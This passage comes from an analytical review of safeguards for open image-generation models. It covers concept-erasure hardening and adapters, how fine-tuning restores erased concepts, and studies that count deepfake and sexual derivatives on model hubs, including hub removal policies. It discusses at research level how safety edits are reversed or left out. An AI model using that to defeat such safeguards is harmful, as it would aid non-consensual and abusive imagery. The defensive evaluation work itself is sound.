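| ESD-u, Van Gogh's style | Returned at checkpoint 6, peak 71.4% | No return, peak 28.6% |
| ESD-u, golf ball | Returned at checkpoint 1, peak 75.0% | Returned at checkpoint 4, peak 40.0% |
| ESD-x, golf ball | Returned at checkpoint 4, peak 55.0% | Returned at checkpoint 4 |
| UCE, Van Gogh's style | No return, peak 24% | No return, peak 14% |

The best result, from the hardened ESD-u model, is close to the classifier's threshold. Most of the Van Gogh percentages match a test of 21 images. If that was the test size, the model made six recognisable pictures, and a seventh would have reached the threshold. Some of the improvement could also come from the 100 extra erasing steps that hardening with ESD involves, since the main results don't include a model that had those steps without the projection. But the directions seem to matter, because hardening with other sports balls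 instead of round white objects delayed the golf ball's return only to checkpoint 2.

UCE failed to erase the golf ball. A classifier still recognised it in 80% of the pictures before any further training, whereas *The Illusion of Unlearning* reported 1% for the same method, concept and base model. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that differences in settings explain the gap. Recognition peaked at 95% with or without hardening. A developer should therefore test whether the erasure worked before trying to make it last.

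The main results include no general measure of image quality, so any loss of quality from hardening is unknown. Hardening takes about six minutes. The researchers estimate that Meta-Unlearning takes roughly two hours, though Li, Gu and colleagues measured twelve. When the researchers compared the two methods, Meta-Unlearning kept the golf ball from returning but let Van Gogh's style return at checkpoint 7. They recommend projection for styles and Meta-Unlearning for objects, but one example of each is too little to support a general rule. They didn't test nudity.

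SHACE, the method from Li, Xiong and colleagues, leaves the most stable attention heads unchanged during erasure instead of adding a hardening stage afterwards.

### Carrying a safety adapter between models

Instead of hardening the weights, a developer can publish the erasure as a separate file for others to attach to their own versions. Lyu and colleagues designed theirs, called SPM, as a rank 1 adapter with a control that depends on the prompt:

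y = Wx + g(vᵀx)u

Here x is a layer's input and y is its output. The vector u is the correction that suppresses the concept, v determines how strongly the input activates it, and g adjusts its strength to the prompt. The software sets g to either the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. For one prompt for a night sky in the style of Van Gogh, the similarity is 0.46, but the whole name appears, so g is 1. For an unrelated prompt, g is small and the picture barely changes.

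SPM's training combines an erasing objective similar to ESD's with a second term that preserves the model's predictions for other concepts, especially distant ones. With Snoopy erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID on ordinary captions stayed at 13.24, compared with 13.68 for ESD. However, SPM erased Snoopy less thoroughly, with similarity to Snoopy falling from 74.4 to 55.5, compared with 44.5 for ESD.

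Lyu and colleagues then took adapters trained on version 1.4 and attached them, without retraining, to version 1.5 and three popular community checkpoints. They show only sample pictures, not rates before and after, so the evidence that the adapters transfer is weak. For one prompt on community models, the nudity adapter did not clothe the figures until the researchers doubled its strength. Adapters therefore need to be tested on each new base model.

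The main advantage of a separate file is that a cooperative developer can fine-tune or merge first and attach the safeguard last, so the earlier changes can't weaken it. This order also worked better in Kim and colleagues' tests on nudity. A separate file also saves work for anyone who maintains many derivatives. Lyu and colleagues estimate that erasing 20 concepts from five models takes 24 hours of computing with SPM and 70 with ESD. But each adapter adds 0.15 seconds to the 3 seconds it normally takes to generate an image, so 20 adapters double the waiting time.

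A careless developer can forget the adapter file, just as the illustrator left out the safety checker, and a hostile one can leave it out on purpose. Merging the adapter into a checkpoint would prevent both, but the correction would then have the same strength for every prompt, and later training could weaken it, as it can any other erasure.

### Editing a shared adapter

LoRAShield, from Chen and colleagues, protects the maker of an adapter rather than the developer of a base model. Someone who shares an adapter of their own face or art style may not want strangers to use it for nude or violent pictures. At the maker's request, the hub edits the adapter before publishing it. In simplified form, the edit replaces the adapter's weight change Δ with a new one, Δ̂, that minimises

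‖(W + Δ̂ + δ)c_bad − (W + Δ)c_safe‖² + η‖Δ̂ − Δ‖²

W is the base model's weight matrix, c_bad is the text vector for an unwanted word such as "nude", and c_safe is the vector for an opposite. The first term makes the unwanted word act like its opposite, and the second, weighted by η, keeps the adapter close to the original. The method prepares for δ, the small change that would weaken the edit most. A language model supplies synonyms and opposites. An edit takes about 14 seconds and needs none of the maker's training images, which makes it practical for a hub with thousands of uploads.

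Chen and colleagues tested two style adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two community derivatives of it. The edit lowered nudity scores from a range of 0.28 to 0.74 to a range of 0.02 to 0.13. On harmless prompts, CLIP scores of about 25 to 35 changed by at most 0.56 points. In nine of the twelve combinations of adapter and base, the edit altered the pictures less than a new random seed did. They also report that the method works on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer design.

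The simple version of the edit seems to work nearly as well as the full one. In one test, the nudity score was 0.02 without the synonyms or the protection against δ, and 0.00 with both. The extra parts may matter more against people who deliberately look for a way around the edit, but that test can't show this.

The protection applies only while the adapter is loaded. That suits its purpose, because a user who removes the adapter also loses the face or style its maker wanted to protect. The researchers tested adversarial prompts and stacks of several adapters. They did not test harmful fine-tuning or incompatible base models, arguing that either would spoil image quality. That is plausible for some changes, but they didn't measure it. They acknowledge that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement adapter.

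### Matching the design to the next developer

| Design | Careless | Cooperative | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | Works without the developer knowing about it | Needs no extra step | Makes retraining harder but doesn't prevent it |
| Gradient projection | Helped with some erasures | Could apply the projection to later training too | Not tested |
| SPM | Lost if the file is missing | Can go on after every other change | Easy to leave out |
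| LoRAShield | Stays in the adapter | Needs no extra step | Tested against prompts and stacking, not retraining |

ResAlign is the best-supported choice for a base-model developer worried about careless fine-tuning, because it doesn't rely on anyone reading the documentation. An SPM-style adapter is a useful addition for cooperative developers, particularly those who merge models. None of these studies merged a hardened checkpoint with an unedited one, so nobody knows whether an edit that withstands fine-tuning still works when a merge halves its strength.

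Good results after benign fine-tuning don't establish that a safeguard will withstand deliberate retraining. The theory behind ResAlign helps to explain why. For a small change ξ in the weights, harm is approximately

H(θ + ξ) ≈ H(θ) + ∇H·ξ + ½ξᵀMξ

where ∇H is the slope of H and the matrix M describes its curvature. Li, Gu and colleagues treat ordinary fine-tuning as a change in a random direction. On average the slope term then cancels out, and the expected rise in harm depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

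Suppose the weights can change in only two directions, with no slope and curvatures of 5 and −5. The curvatures sum to 0, so random changes have no effect on average, but a change of size 1 along the first direction raises harm by 2.5. Each step of training on the forbidden subject moves the weights in a direction that makes the subject easier to draw, so the changes aren't random. The researchers acknowledge that a small sum can hide steep directions. Their simulations should flatten the directions they cover, but a hostile developer can choose others.

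Resistance to later training also conflicts with what makes open models useful. People want a model that can learn a new dog or art style from a few pictures, and the same ability lets it relearn an erased subject. Creţu and colleagues found this even with a character the model had never seen. Li, Gu and colleagues consider perfect resistance to harmful training "inherently difficult-if not impossible". When they mixed sexual images into the training data, every method got worse as the share grew, although ResAlign remained the safest. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports reversing leading erasure methods that work by fine-tuning.

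Claims that a defence resists hostile developers need testing by people who know how the defence works and can adapt their attacks to it. Such tests have been rare. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 recent defences for foundation models in general and finds that the defences' creators had mostly used fixed attacks, which take no account of the defence.

Base developers should say exactly what they tested, because "resists tampering" is too broad a claim for any of these designs. For Alder 1.1, it would be more useful to name the release, the kinds of later training, and the unsafe rates before and after. The developer should also say that nobody has tested merging or deliberate retraining. It would also need to run its own tests on a current model, since most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1 and none from FLUX.

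## Measuring misuse of derivatives

Knowing how much harm derivatives do helps developers judge whether a more durable safeguard is worth the time and possible loss of image quality. Researchers have found tens of thousands of derivatives made to depict real people or to produce content that hubs restrict, but their studies don't measure how much harm these models add beyond what the base models could already do.

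The studies also count different things, and a count of models is poor evidence about the number of images or victims. Suppose someone uploads an adapter of a colleague's face, 500 people download it, and 20 of them make a total of 3,000 sexual images with it. A study could count this as one model, 500 downloads, 3,000 images or one victim. A single model that undresses people in photographs, however, could have thousands of victims.

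### Models made to depict real people

The most widely cited count comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) of the models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. There were 34,439 such models, 80% of them LoRA adapters, and they had been downloaded 14,908,183 times in total. An initial check suggested that nearly all were designed to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Some of those people were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

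The study's best-known figure, that 96% of such models target women, comes from a different, smaller set. The researchers took models on Civitai and Hugging Face with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged that 2,081 depicted real people, 2,006 of them women. (The paper gives the total as 2,083, but its parts add up to 2,081.) In the larger set, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models also depicted women.

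It is harder to say how many of the models were meant for making sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and "sexy" can describe a clothed portrait. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate images, so they couldn't check what the models produced. None of the model cards they examined mentioned the depicted person's consent.

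The models were downloaded about 433 times each on average. Some people probably downloaded a file twice or never used it, while others may have made thousands of pictures from one download. All 34,439 models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975.

Wagner and Cetinic assembled a larger dataset for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), with metadata for 231,252 Civitai models and 40,630,560 images, or about 176 images per model. They argue that personalising models has normalised harm to women. If they counted models in the same way as the Oxford team, the "Celebrity" models would be about 15% of the total, though the two datasets may cover different dates. People who make sexual images of a classmate or colleague have good reason not to post them on a public hub, so the dataset could include few of the most harmful images.

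### What people paid for

Civitai also lets users offer a reward, in its own virtual currency, to anyone who makes what they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for LoRA adapters (2,984), which buyers could reuse, and the next most common were for images (1,475). Rewards averaged about $6 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest.

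The researchers classed 48% of the requests as adult, but the share depends heavily on the definition. They counted a request as adult if its text asked for adult content or if any example image had a Civitai rating of "R" or higher, which covers graphic violence and partial nudity as well as explicit sex. By the image ratings alone, 43% were adult. When the team ran OpenAI's moderation software on example images, it flagged sexual content in 1,092 of the 4,704 requests that included them, or 23%.

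Requests to depict real people were much rarer. Of the 323 such requests, 289 were for women and 24 were for adult content. The figure of 24 is probably too low, because OpenAI's models refused to process the explicit example images. For those requests, the software read only the title and description and could miss a person who appeared only in the pictures. A buyer can also request an innocent-looking adapter of an actress and then use it to make sexual images, so the number of adapters used that way could be far higher.

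### Models advertised for restricted uses

The eight-hub study has the broadest definition of harm. Wang and colleagues read the policies of seven hubs (the eighth publishes none) and grouped everything that any of them prohibited or restricted into ten categories with 17 subcategories. They searched the hubs for 99 keywords drawn from the policies and found 42,906 candidate models. They then used GPT-5 to classify each model from its title, tags, description and examples. GPT-5 classified 28,948 as text-to-image models, of which it classified 23,947 as advertised for at least one restricted use.

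Two experts checked random samples of 500 models at each stage. GPT-5 made no false positives when identifying text-to-image models, though it missed about 10% of them. When it assigned harmful uses, about 12% of its positive labels were wrong. In one case it read a copyright disclaimer as evidence of infringement. These are good results for software that reads only descriptions, but a correct label doesn't mean that anyone has used the model to abuse someone.

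The table gives the largest subcategories and those closest to abuse. A model can have several labels.

| Advertised use | Models | Share of all 23,947 | Hubs that restrict it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 73% | 3 |
| Explicit anatomy or fetishes | 9,623 | 40% | 4 |
| Copyrighted characters and similar | 9,065 | 38% | 7 |
| Realistic sexual content | 5,934 | 25% | 3 |
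| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5% | 5 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4% | 4 |
| Likeness of a real person | 935 | 4% | 7 |

Four of the seven hubs, including Civitai, which hosts the most of these models, don't restrict the content in the largest subcategory. Many of the models may therefore comply with their hub's rules. An adapter for a cartoon character may infringe copyright, and an adapter for drawings of adults in suggestive poses may be unwelcome on a family website, but neither necessarily involves a real victim. The last three rows are closer to the abuse that most worries developers. They cover 2,989 models (12%), or fewer if some models have more than one of these labels.

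Wang and colleagues counted 935 likeness models across eight hubs, while Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 in the Oxford study. The difference in how the teams searched helps explain the gap. Hawkins and colleagues used a tag that uploaders applied to their own models. Wang and colleagues searched for words taken from hub policies, which would miss an adapter with only a person's name as its title. Civitai also began removing models of real people in May 2025, after the Oxford data ended and a year before the eight-hub data did. The lower count therefore shows only that few such models were easy to find with those keywords, and is not evidence that people have mostly stopped making them.

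Duplicates, however, inflate the total. It includes 9,760 entries labelled as mirrored from another hub, and the remaining 14,187 still include several versions of some models.

Downloads are even more uneven. They average 8,801 per model, but about 92% of the total comes from one site that mainly lists models hosted elsewhere. That site averages 23,023 downloads per model, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, where many of its listings originated. The sites may count downloads differently, so the combined total may be unreliable. Download counts also exclude people who use a model through someone else's server. Two companies offered 3,930 of the models that way and didn't disclose how often customers used them.

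### Comparing derivatives with their bases

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models produce the content advertised. They chose 11 models for each subcategory where enough were available, 170 in all, and compared them with 18 base models. Each model received 34 harmful prompts, two per subcategory. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored each image for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Its scores agreed well with human judges' scores on 100 images (a kappa of 0.75).

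| Models | Prompts | Average harmfulness | With the maker's trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 bases | All 34 | 3.07 | None declared |
| 170 derivatives | All 34 | 3.12 | 3.16 |
| 170 derivatives | Only those matching each model's advertised use | 3.42 | 3.49 |

On the same 34 prompts, the derivatives scored only 0.05 higher than the bases. The researchers emphasise the rise from 3.07 to 3.42 and conclude that the derivatives specialise in harmful content. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different mixes of prompts. Suppose a derivative and its base both score 4 on prompts for nudity and 2 on an equal number of prompts for political misinformation. The base averages 3 across all the prompts. If the derivative advertises nudity, it averages 4 on its target prompts, and the 1-point gap comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

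Choosing about the same number of models per subcategory should have kept the real mix more balanced than that. But 62% of the models in the full dataset have more than one label, and sexual uses are by far the most common, so sexual prompts probably count for more in the third row than in the first. A fair comparison would run each derivative's target prompts on its own base model. The researchers already have images from the base models for all 34 prompts, so they could calculate this without generating new ones.

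Even the first two rows don't compare each derivative with its own parent. The average for the bases weights all 18 equally, while the derivatives cluster around a few popular families. Many of the "bases" are also derivatives. Of the 22,135 models that disclose a base (92% of the total), 58% name a family descended from SDXL. If earlier fine-tuning had already made such a family more likely to produce sexual images, the comparison would attribute that change to the base and understate the total effect of derivation.

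The effect of trigger words is easier to interpret because the models and prompts stay the same. Adding trigger words raised harmfulness on the target prompts very slightly, by 0.07.

These scores don't capture the harm an adapter adds by reproducing a real person's likeness, because the test didn't measure resemblance. The judge rates how harmful a picture looks, so a nude picture of an invented woman could get the same score as one of an identifiable woman who never agreed to it.

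### What people make and share on forums

Two teams studied forums to see what people do with the models. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts from a 4chan board for sexual requests over 41 days in early 2026. Using automatic detectors, they identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos as AI-made sexual content depicting real people without their consent. They included every video they could process in this count, after a manual check of 200 found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

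The team classed 55.8% of the items as depicting people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, and described this as a shift towards ordinary people. At least part of the difference comes from the choice of site. The earlier research covered sites such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities, whereas on 4chan anyone can post a photograph and ask for it to be altered. The finding that most targets on this board are private individuals is still useful, though the classifier that separated them from celebrities was right only 88% of the time.

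This is also the closest any of these studies comes to counting adult victims. About 10,700 items depicted 2,700 celebrities, or roughly four items each. If private individuals appeared equally often, the other 13,400 items would depict about 3,400 more people. This estimate is rough and could well be too low, because Cui and colleagues report that private individuals typically appeared in only a few items each.

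They also used a commercial detector to identify the model family behind each item. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images and FLUX.1 for 15.3%, while Alibaba's Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. The detector can't tell a base model from its derivatives within a family. They excluded partly edited photographs from this analysis because the detector often mistakes them for real ones.

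There is some indirect evidence that derivatives were involved. Users shared 4,216 working links to fine-tuned models. The publishers described 1,451 of these as adult, and 864 of those were adapters of particular people. Cui and colleagues argue that the mix of families among the shared models matches the mix among the images, which would confirm that people used them. But the match is loose, since FLUX.1 accounts for 29.5% of the shared models and only about half that share of the images. SDXL, the most common base for shared adapters, generated 36.4% of the celebrity images and 18.2% of the others. This is better evidence, because adapters of celebrities are easy to find and few people publish adapters of private individuals.

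In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied the text, but not the images, of 282,154 posts on a different 4chan board and 78,308 Reddit submissions from June to November 2025. About 12% of the 4chan posts mentioned a tool or other resource, most often a LoRA adapter. The guides that members passed to newcomers led to 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities and none of men. On Reddit, the team instead found promotion of 54 commercial apps for undressing people in photographs.

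The researchers found 17,702 requests for images on 4chan and counted 62 that were fulfilled by a reply. The true number of fulfilled requests is probably higher, because someone could post an image without linking it to the request, and the software that labelled the posts often missed relevant ones. The requests are evidence of what people wanted, but the researchers couldn't tell how many led to an image.

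Learning from other members may matter as much as access to files. Among named users, 71 started posting generated images during the study, and 40 of them had already interacted with someone who taught others. Medeiros and colleagues suggest disrupting these teachers. But the teaching may not have led those 40 to make images. People who post a lot are likely to meet teachers anyway, and the study doesn't report what share of similar users who never made images had also interacted with one.

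### Requests to hosted image editors

People can misuse a model without downloading it. Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model in their browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin's report for the non-profit AI Forensics, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), examined Spaces in three ways in June and July 2026.

Wang and colleagues first used a language model to review the code of the most popular Spaces for generating images and video. Only 3% checked the output, typically with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. When the researchers ran that checker on six of their harmful derivatives, it flagged 17% of the attempts, but it mainly targets sexual content, and only 10 of the 34 prompts came from the sexual subcategories. A prompt filter flagged 94%. It is therefore a better option for hosts than the checker, provided it doesn't also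 block too many harmless requests.

Next, the researchers asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so at the first plain request. The result shows how easy the capability is to reach, but it is weak evidence about derivatives because the report doesn't distinguish the base models from the modified versions.

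Finally, they set up image-editing Spaces that recorded what visitors asked for and always returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions, of which 73% (about 790) were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests, which agrees with the forum evidence that most targets are not famous.

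Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, since they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high. Every request failed, and people who wanted sexual images may have reworded their requests and retried several times, while those who wanted a background removed gave up. The researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, which protected visitors' privacy but makes it impossible to count the people who made the requests. Some of the uploaded pictures may also have been AI-generated, so the number of real people pictured is unknown too.

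The researchers sent their findings to Hugging Face before publication and say they included some of its feedback, but the report doesn't include the company's reply. The report notes that Hugging Face's policy already prohibits sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. Two days after the report came out, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company to ask how it had reviewed such Spaces before making them public.

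### Child sexual abuse imagery

Researchers can't lawfully test models for child sexual abuse material, so the best figures come from hotlines. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove this material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). This was 14% more than in 2024.

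The total rose modestly, but the type of material changed greatly. The number of videos went from 13 to 3,443, according to Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM in just one year*. If the 8,029 includes those videos and both years used the same definitions, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,586. But in October 2026 the charity announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025, according to a headline listed on the page of the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

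Reports rose much more steeply in 2025 than items, which rose by 14%. The IWF received 491 reports containing such material, up from 193, a rise of 154% according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Reports and items can rise at different rates because one report can contain a single image or a large collection. All of these figures depend on how much material exists, how hard analysts look and how readily people report it.

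None of these figures is a count of children. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that its figures may count the same child more than once, because some creators make large sets of images of one child. The closest figure to a victim count comes from a British service where children can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and many children never report such images.

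The hotline totals also combine images from every kind of generator. A regulator can use them as evidence that the problem is growing, but they can't show how much of the growth comes from derivatives of open models.

### How much harm derivatives add

Answering that requires comparing the harm that occurs now with the harm that would occur if the same people had every tool except the derivatives. Suppose people make 100 abusive images with derivatives in a month, and would have made 60 of them anyway with an unmodified base model or a commercial website. The derivatives then added 40 images. The studies above provide evidence about how many images people make with derivatives, but very little about how many of those they would have made without them.

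The case that derivatives add a lot is strongest for text-generated pictures of particular people. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which Stable Diffusion models readily made sexual images but were less able to depict a named individual without further training. An adapter supplies that ability to everyone who downloads it. Users also posted 2,984 requests offering rewards for adapters, which they would have had little reason to do if the base models already gave them what they wanted. Most of those requests were not for real people, however, so they are better evidence that adapters add new abilities than that they add abuse.

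Fine-tuning can restore a model's ability to make sexual content after its developer has filtered such content out of the training data. Alibaba reported filtering the training data for Wan, yet Wan made most of the videos on the 4chan board. Fine-tuned versions may account for many of those videos, but the detector can't distinguish their output from the original model's, and nobody knows how well the filter worked.

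A derivative may add much less for someone who has a photograph of the victim. An image-editing model can keep the face and change the rest, so nobody needs to train an adapter. Seven of the nine popular editing models that AI Forensics tested would do this on request. If most of those seven are unmodified base models, removing derivatives would not prevent this kind of misuse. That matters because private individuals seem to be the most common targets.

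People can also switch to closed services. Of the posts that Medeiros and colleagues analysed, slightly more mentioned xAI's Grok (1,295) than Stable Diffusion (1,167). But probably not everyone would switch. Three quarters of the requests for resources on 4chan were for tools that people could run themselves, and users there often criticised commercial undressing apps. Some would pay for a website or learn to train their own adapter, and others would give up.

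*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compares deepfake forums with a weighted combination of other forums that followed a similar trend beforehand, to estimate what would have happened without a new law or a site closure. Researchers could use the same technique to estimate how the number of abusive images changes when a hub suddenly removes a large group of derivatives. This would capture the effect of the removal on one forum, including any switch to other tools, but would miss people who moved to private channels.

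Until someone does this, a developer or regulator has to judge the added harm case by case. A general sexual adapter may add little harm if the base model already makes nude images freely. But an adapter made to depict a private individual could account for most of the harm that person suffers, even if only a few people download it.

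## Removing harmful derivatives from model hubs

To protect the people a harmful model depicts, a hub has to remove the model early. It also has to deal with copies on other sites and with models that people have already built from the removed one.

### The decisions a hub has to make

A hub first sets rules for what people may upload. These can cover a model's subject, the uses its maker advertises, or what the model is able to produce. Rules about subjects are the easiest to apply, because a moderator can often tell from a model's page that an adapter depicts a particular actress. Rules about what a model can produce require tests, and the direct test for child sexual abuse material would be to try to generate it, which nobody can lawfully do.

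The hub then has to find the models that break its rules, either by checking uploads in advance or by waiting for complaints. *Safety by Design One Year of Progress*, a review by Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, found that hubs don't consistently check in advance. In 2024 Civitai relied heavily on reports from users. People who reported a model had to provide evidence that it had made the offending image (Portnoff, 2024, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). This requirement protects model makers from false accusations, since the image could have come from a different model. But when the complaint is about child abuse imagery, the person reporting the model may have to handle an illegal picture.

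Civitai received 13,156 reports of models breaking child safety rules in roughly a year, according to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025). By January 2025 it had retroactively removed 183 models optimised for making child sexual abuse material and blocked more than 400 attempts to upload such models (Thorn, 2025). Civitai supplied these numbers, and Thorn did not verify them. Many reports can concern the same model, so the totals don't show how often users were right, but they suggest how much reading goes into each removal.

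A hub can stop offering a model for download without deleting the file. Civitai has kept some models available only on its own image generator, where its filters apply. If a hub does delete a model, it should keep a public record of the file's hash (a fingerprint calculated from its contents), its parent models and the reason for deletion. Without that record, every descendant's lineage has a gap, as happened in the Alder example when the architectural model was deleted. The hub should also search for identical files and list the descendants that need review.

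Model makers need a way to appeal because both people and software misread model pages. In the eight-hub study, Wang and colleagues' classifier put one model in the "political misinformation" group because its description warned against using it for political manipulation. A person reading the page could correct that error in a minute. If the dispute is about what a model can produce, a paired test against its base model would be better evidence than the description.

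A hub that generates images for its users also has to decide which prompts and pictures to block.

### How Civitai's rules changed

In December 2023, Civitai's image generator began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

Pressure from payment companies then led Civitai to impose much broader restrictions. Civitai (2025) wrote that the companies had told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to process payments. On 23 April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*.

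These changes didn't satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. Civitai warned customers in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop serving it on 23 May. The processor stopped service a day early, and Civitai announced the same day that it would remove every model and image of a real person.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned content depicting real people, including private individuals as well as celebrities, and harmless pictures as well as sexual ones. The ban also covered fan art of a film character played by a well-known actor. Civitai cited the Take It Down Act, a US law signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. But it also said it had to finish the change that week to prepare for new payment partners, so the deadline seems to have come from them. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) expected the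 ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

Stability AI, a base model developer, prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Because of this change, Civitai withdrew the company's core models from its image generator on 30 July (Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025)).

In October 2025 Civitai opened a separate safe-for-work site that accepted credit cards. On the main site, users could no longer generate adult images with the free credits they earned. In April 2026 the main address became the safe-for-work site and adult content moved to a second one, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says in its advertisement *The creator-first Civitai alternative* that the adult site accepts only cryptocurrency.

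Both sites were still running in late 2026. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* describes a game in which users earn the site's currency for moderating content, at a basic rate of one unit for every four correct votes. The ban on models of real people also appears to have lasted, since Wang and colleagues, whose data run to May 2026, list Civitai among the hubs that restrict such models.

### What removal achieved

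Wang and colleagues report that hubs had mirrored 40.76% of the harmful models in the study, and that 11.99% remained available after removal from their original hub. The percentages have different denominators, and each would change a great deal if calculated with a different one.

| What the figure counts | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored entries, all eight hubs | 9,760 of 23,947 | 40.8% |
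| Mirrored entries, without the aggregator | 1,442 of 15,629 | 9.2% |
| Removed but still reachable, as a share of the aggregator's entries | 997 of 8,318 | 12.0% |
| Removed but still reachable, as a share of the aggregator's entries from Civitai | 997 of 5,728 | 17.4% |
| Removed but still reachable, as a share of the whole study | 997 of 23,947 | 4.2% |

The aggregator lists models hosted elsewhere, so all 8,318 of its entries are mirrors. If they are included, the mirrored share depends mostly on the size of that site. Without them, the share falls to about 9%. That may be too low, because the researchers could count only copies that a hub had labelled as mirrored, and four of the other seven hubs had none. On the three that did label copies, the share was 23%, 39% and 93%.

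The 11.99% is a share of the aggregator's entries, although the study's abstract gives it as a share of all the harmful models. All 997 removed models came from Civitai. Their makers may have deleted some of them, which looks the same on the hub as a ban.

These percentages don't measure how often removal fails. To measure that, a researcher would need to start with a list of removed models and check how many are still available. Wang and colleagues instead found removed models through their surviving copies, so their data leaves out any model that Civitai deleted and nobody copied. The 997 survivors would be about half of all such models if Civitai removed 2,000, but only about 5% if it removed 20,000.

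Journalists have come closer to the right comparison for models of real people by starting from what Civitai removed. 404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models after the May rule change. It obtained a list of the deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic and found about 5,000 of them, or roughly 10%, on another hub. The share still available is probably higher, since people may have put copies elsewhere.

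Removing a model can still limit its use when a copy survives, because people have to know that the copy exists and where to find it. The teenagers with little technical skill whom Kamachee and colleagues describe may give up before finding it. Nobody has measured how far downloads of a removed model fall, which would be more informative than counting copies.

### Did the April rules cause a migration?

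Wang and colleagues found a large spike in harmful models with a creation date in April 2025. About 62% of these models were on the aggregator, and 79% of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, so that day accounts for about half of the month's total. Because Civitai had announced stricter rules the day before, the researchers describe the spike as a rapid migration to a site with less moderation.

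If makers had moved, they should have uploaded less to Civitai afterwards. New harmful models there fell by about 1%, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This comparison is a reasonable test of the April rules but a weak test of the later ban on real people, which came with only nine days of May left.

Bulk archiving explains the data better than makers leaving Civitai, because thousands of separate makers would be unlikely to move on the same day. On an aggregator, the creation date can be the day someone added the listing, not the day the maker published the model. One person or program could have added thousands of listings at once without any maker moving.

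Other evidence also suggests that people save models when they expect a hub to delete them. Slashdot, summarising 404 Media's reporting, describes Civitai users organising an archiving effort in May, before its ban on content depicting real people. That was too late to explain what happened on 24 April. In *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns*, a maker of adapters reports that engagement with their models peaked on 24 April. A rush to save files could have caused that peak, but one person's figures are weak evidence, and the aggregator might have scheduled a large import for that day anyway.

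The announcement may well have prompted the copying, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that strict rules drove the makers away. The researchers could test this by checking whether makers whose models appeared on the aggregator published their next models on Civitai or elsewhere.

How a hub should introduce a new rule depends on whether makers are leaving or other people are copying their files. If makers were leaving, a hub might hesitate to tighten its rules at all. If other people are copying files, the hub can end public downloads before it announces the change and let makers retrieve their own work. Civitai's May policy gave uploaders a short period of private access, but users already expected the change.

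### Four approaches compared

| Approach | What it misses | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file hashes | Changed files and models nobody has reported | A wrong listing can spread to every hub |
| Lineage-based review | Undeclared parents and most separate adapters | Delays, or removal for a distant ancestor |
| Payment pressure | Sites that don't depend on card payments | Loss of lawful adult work and income |
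| Checks run by the host | Images people make on their own computers | Wrongly blocked pictures and less privacy |

### Sharing file hashes

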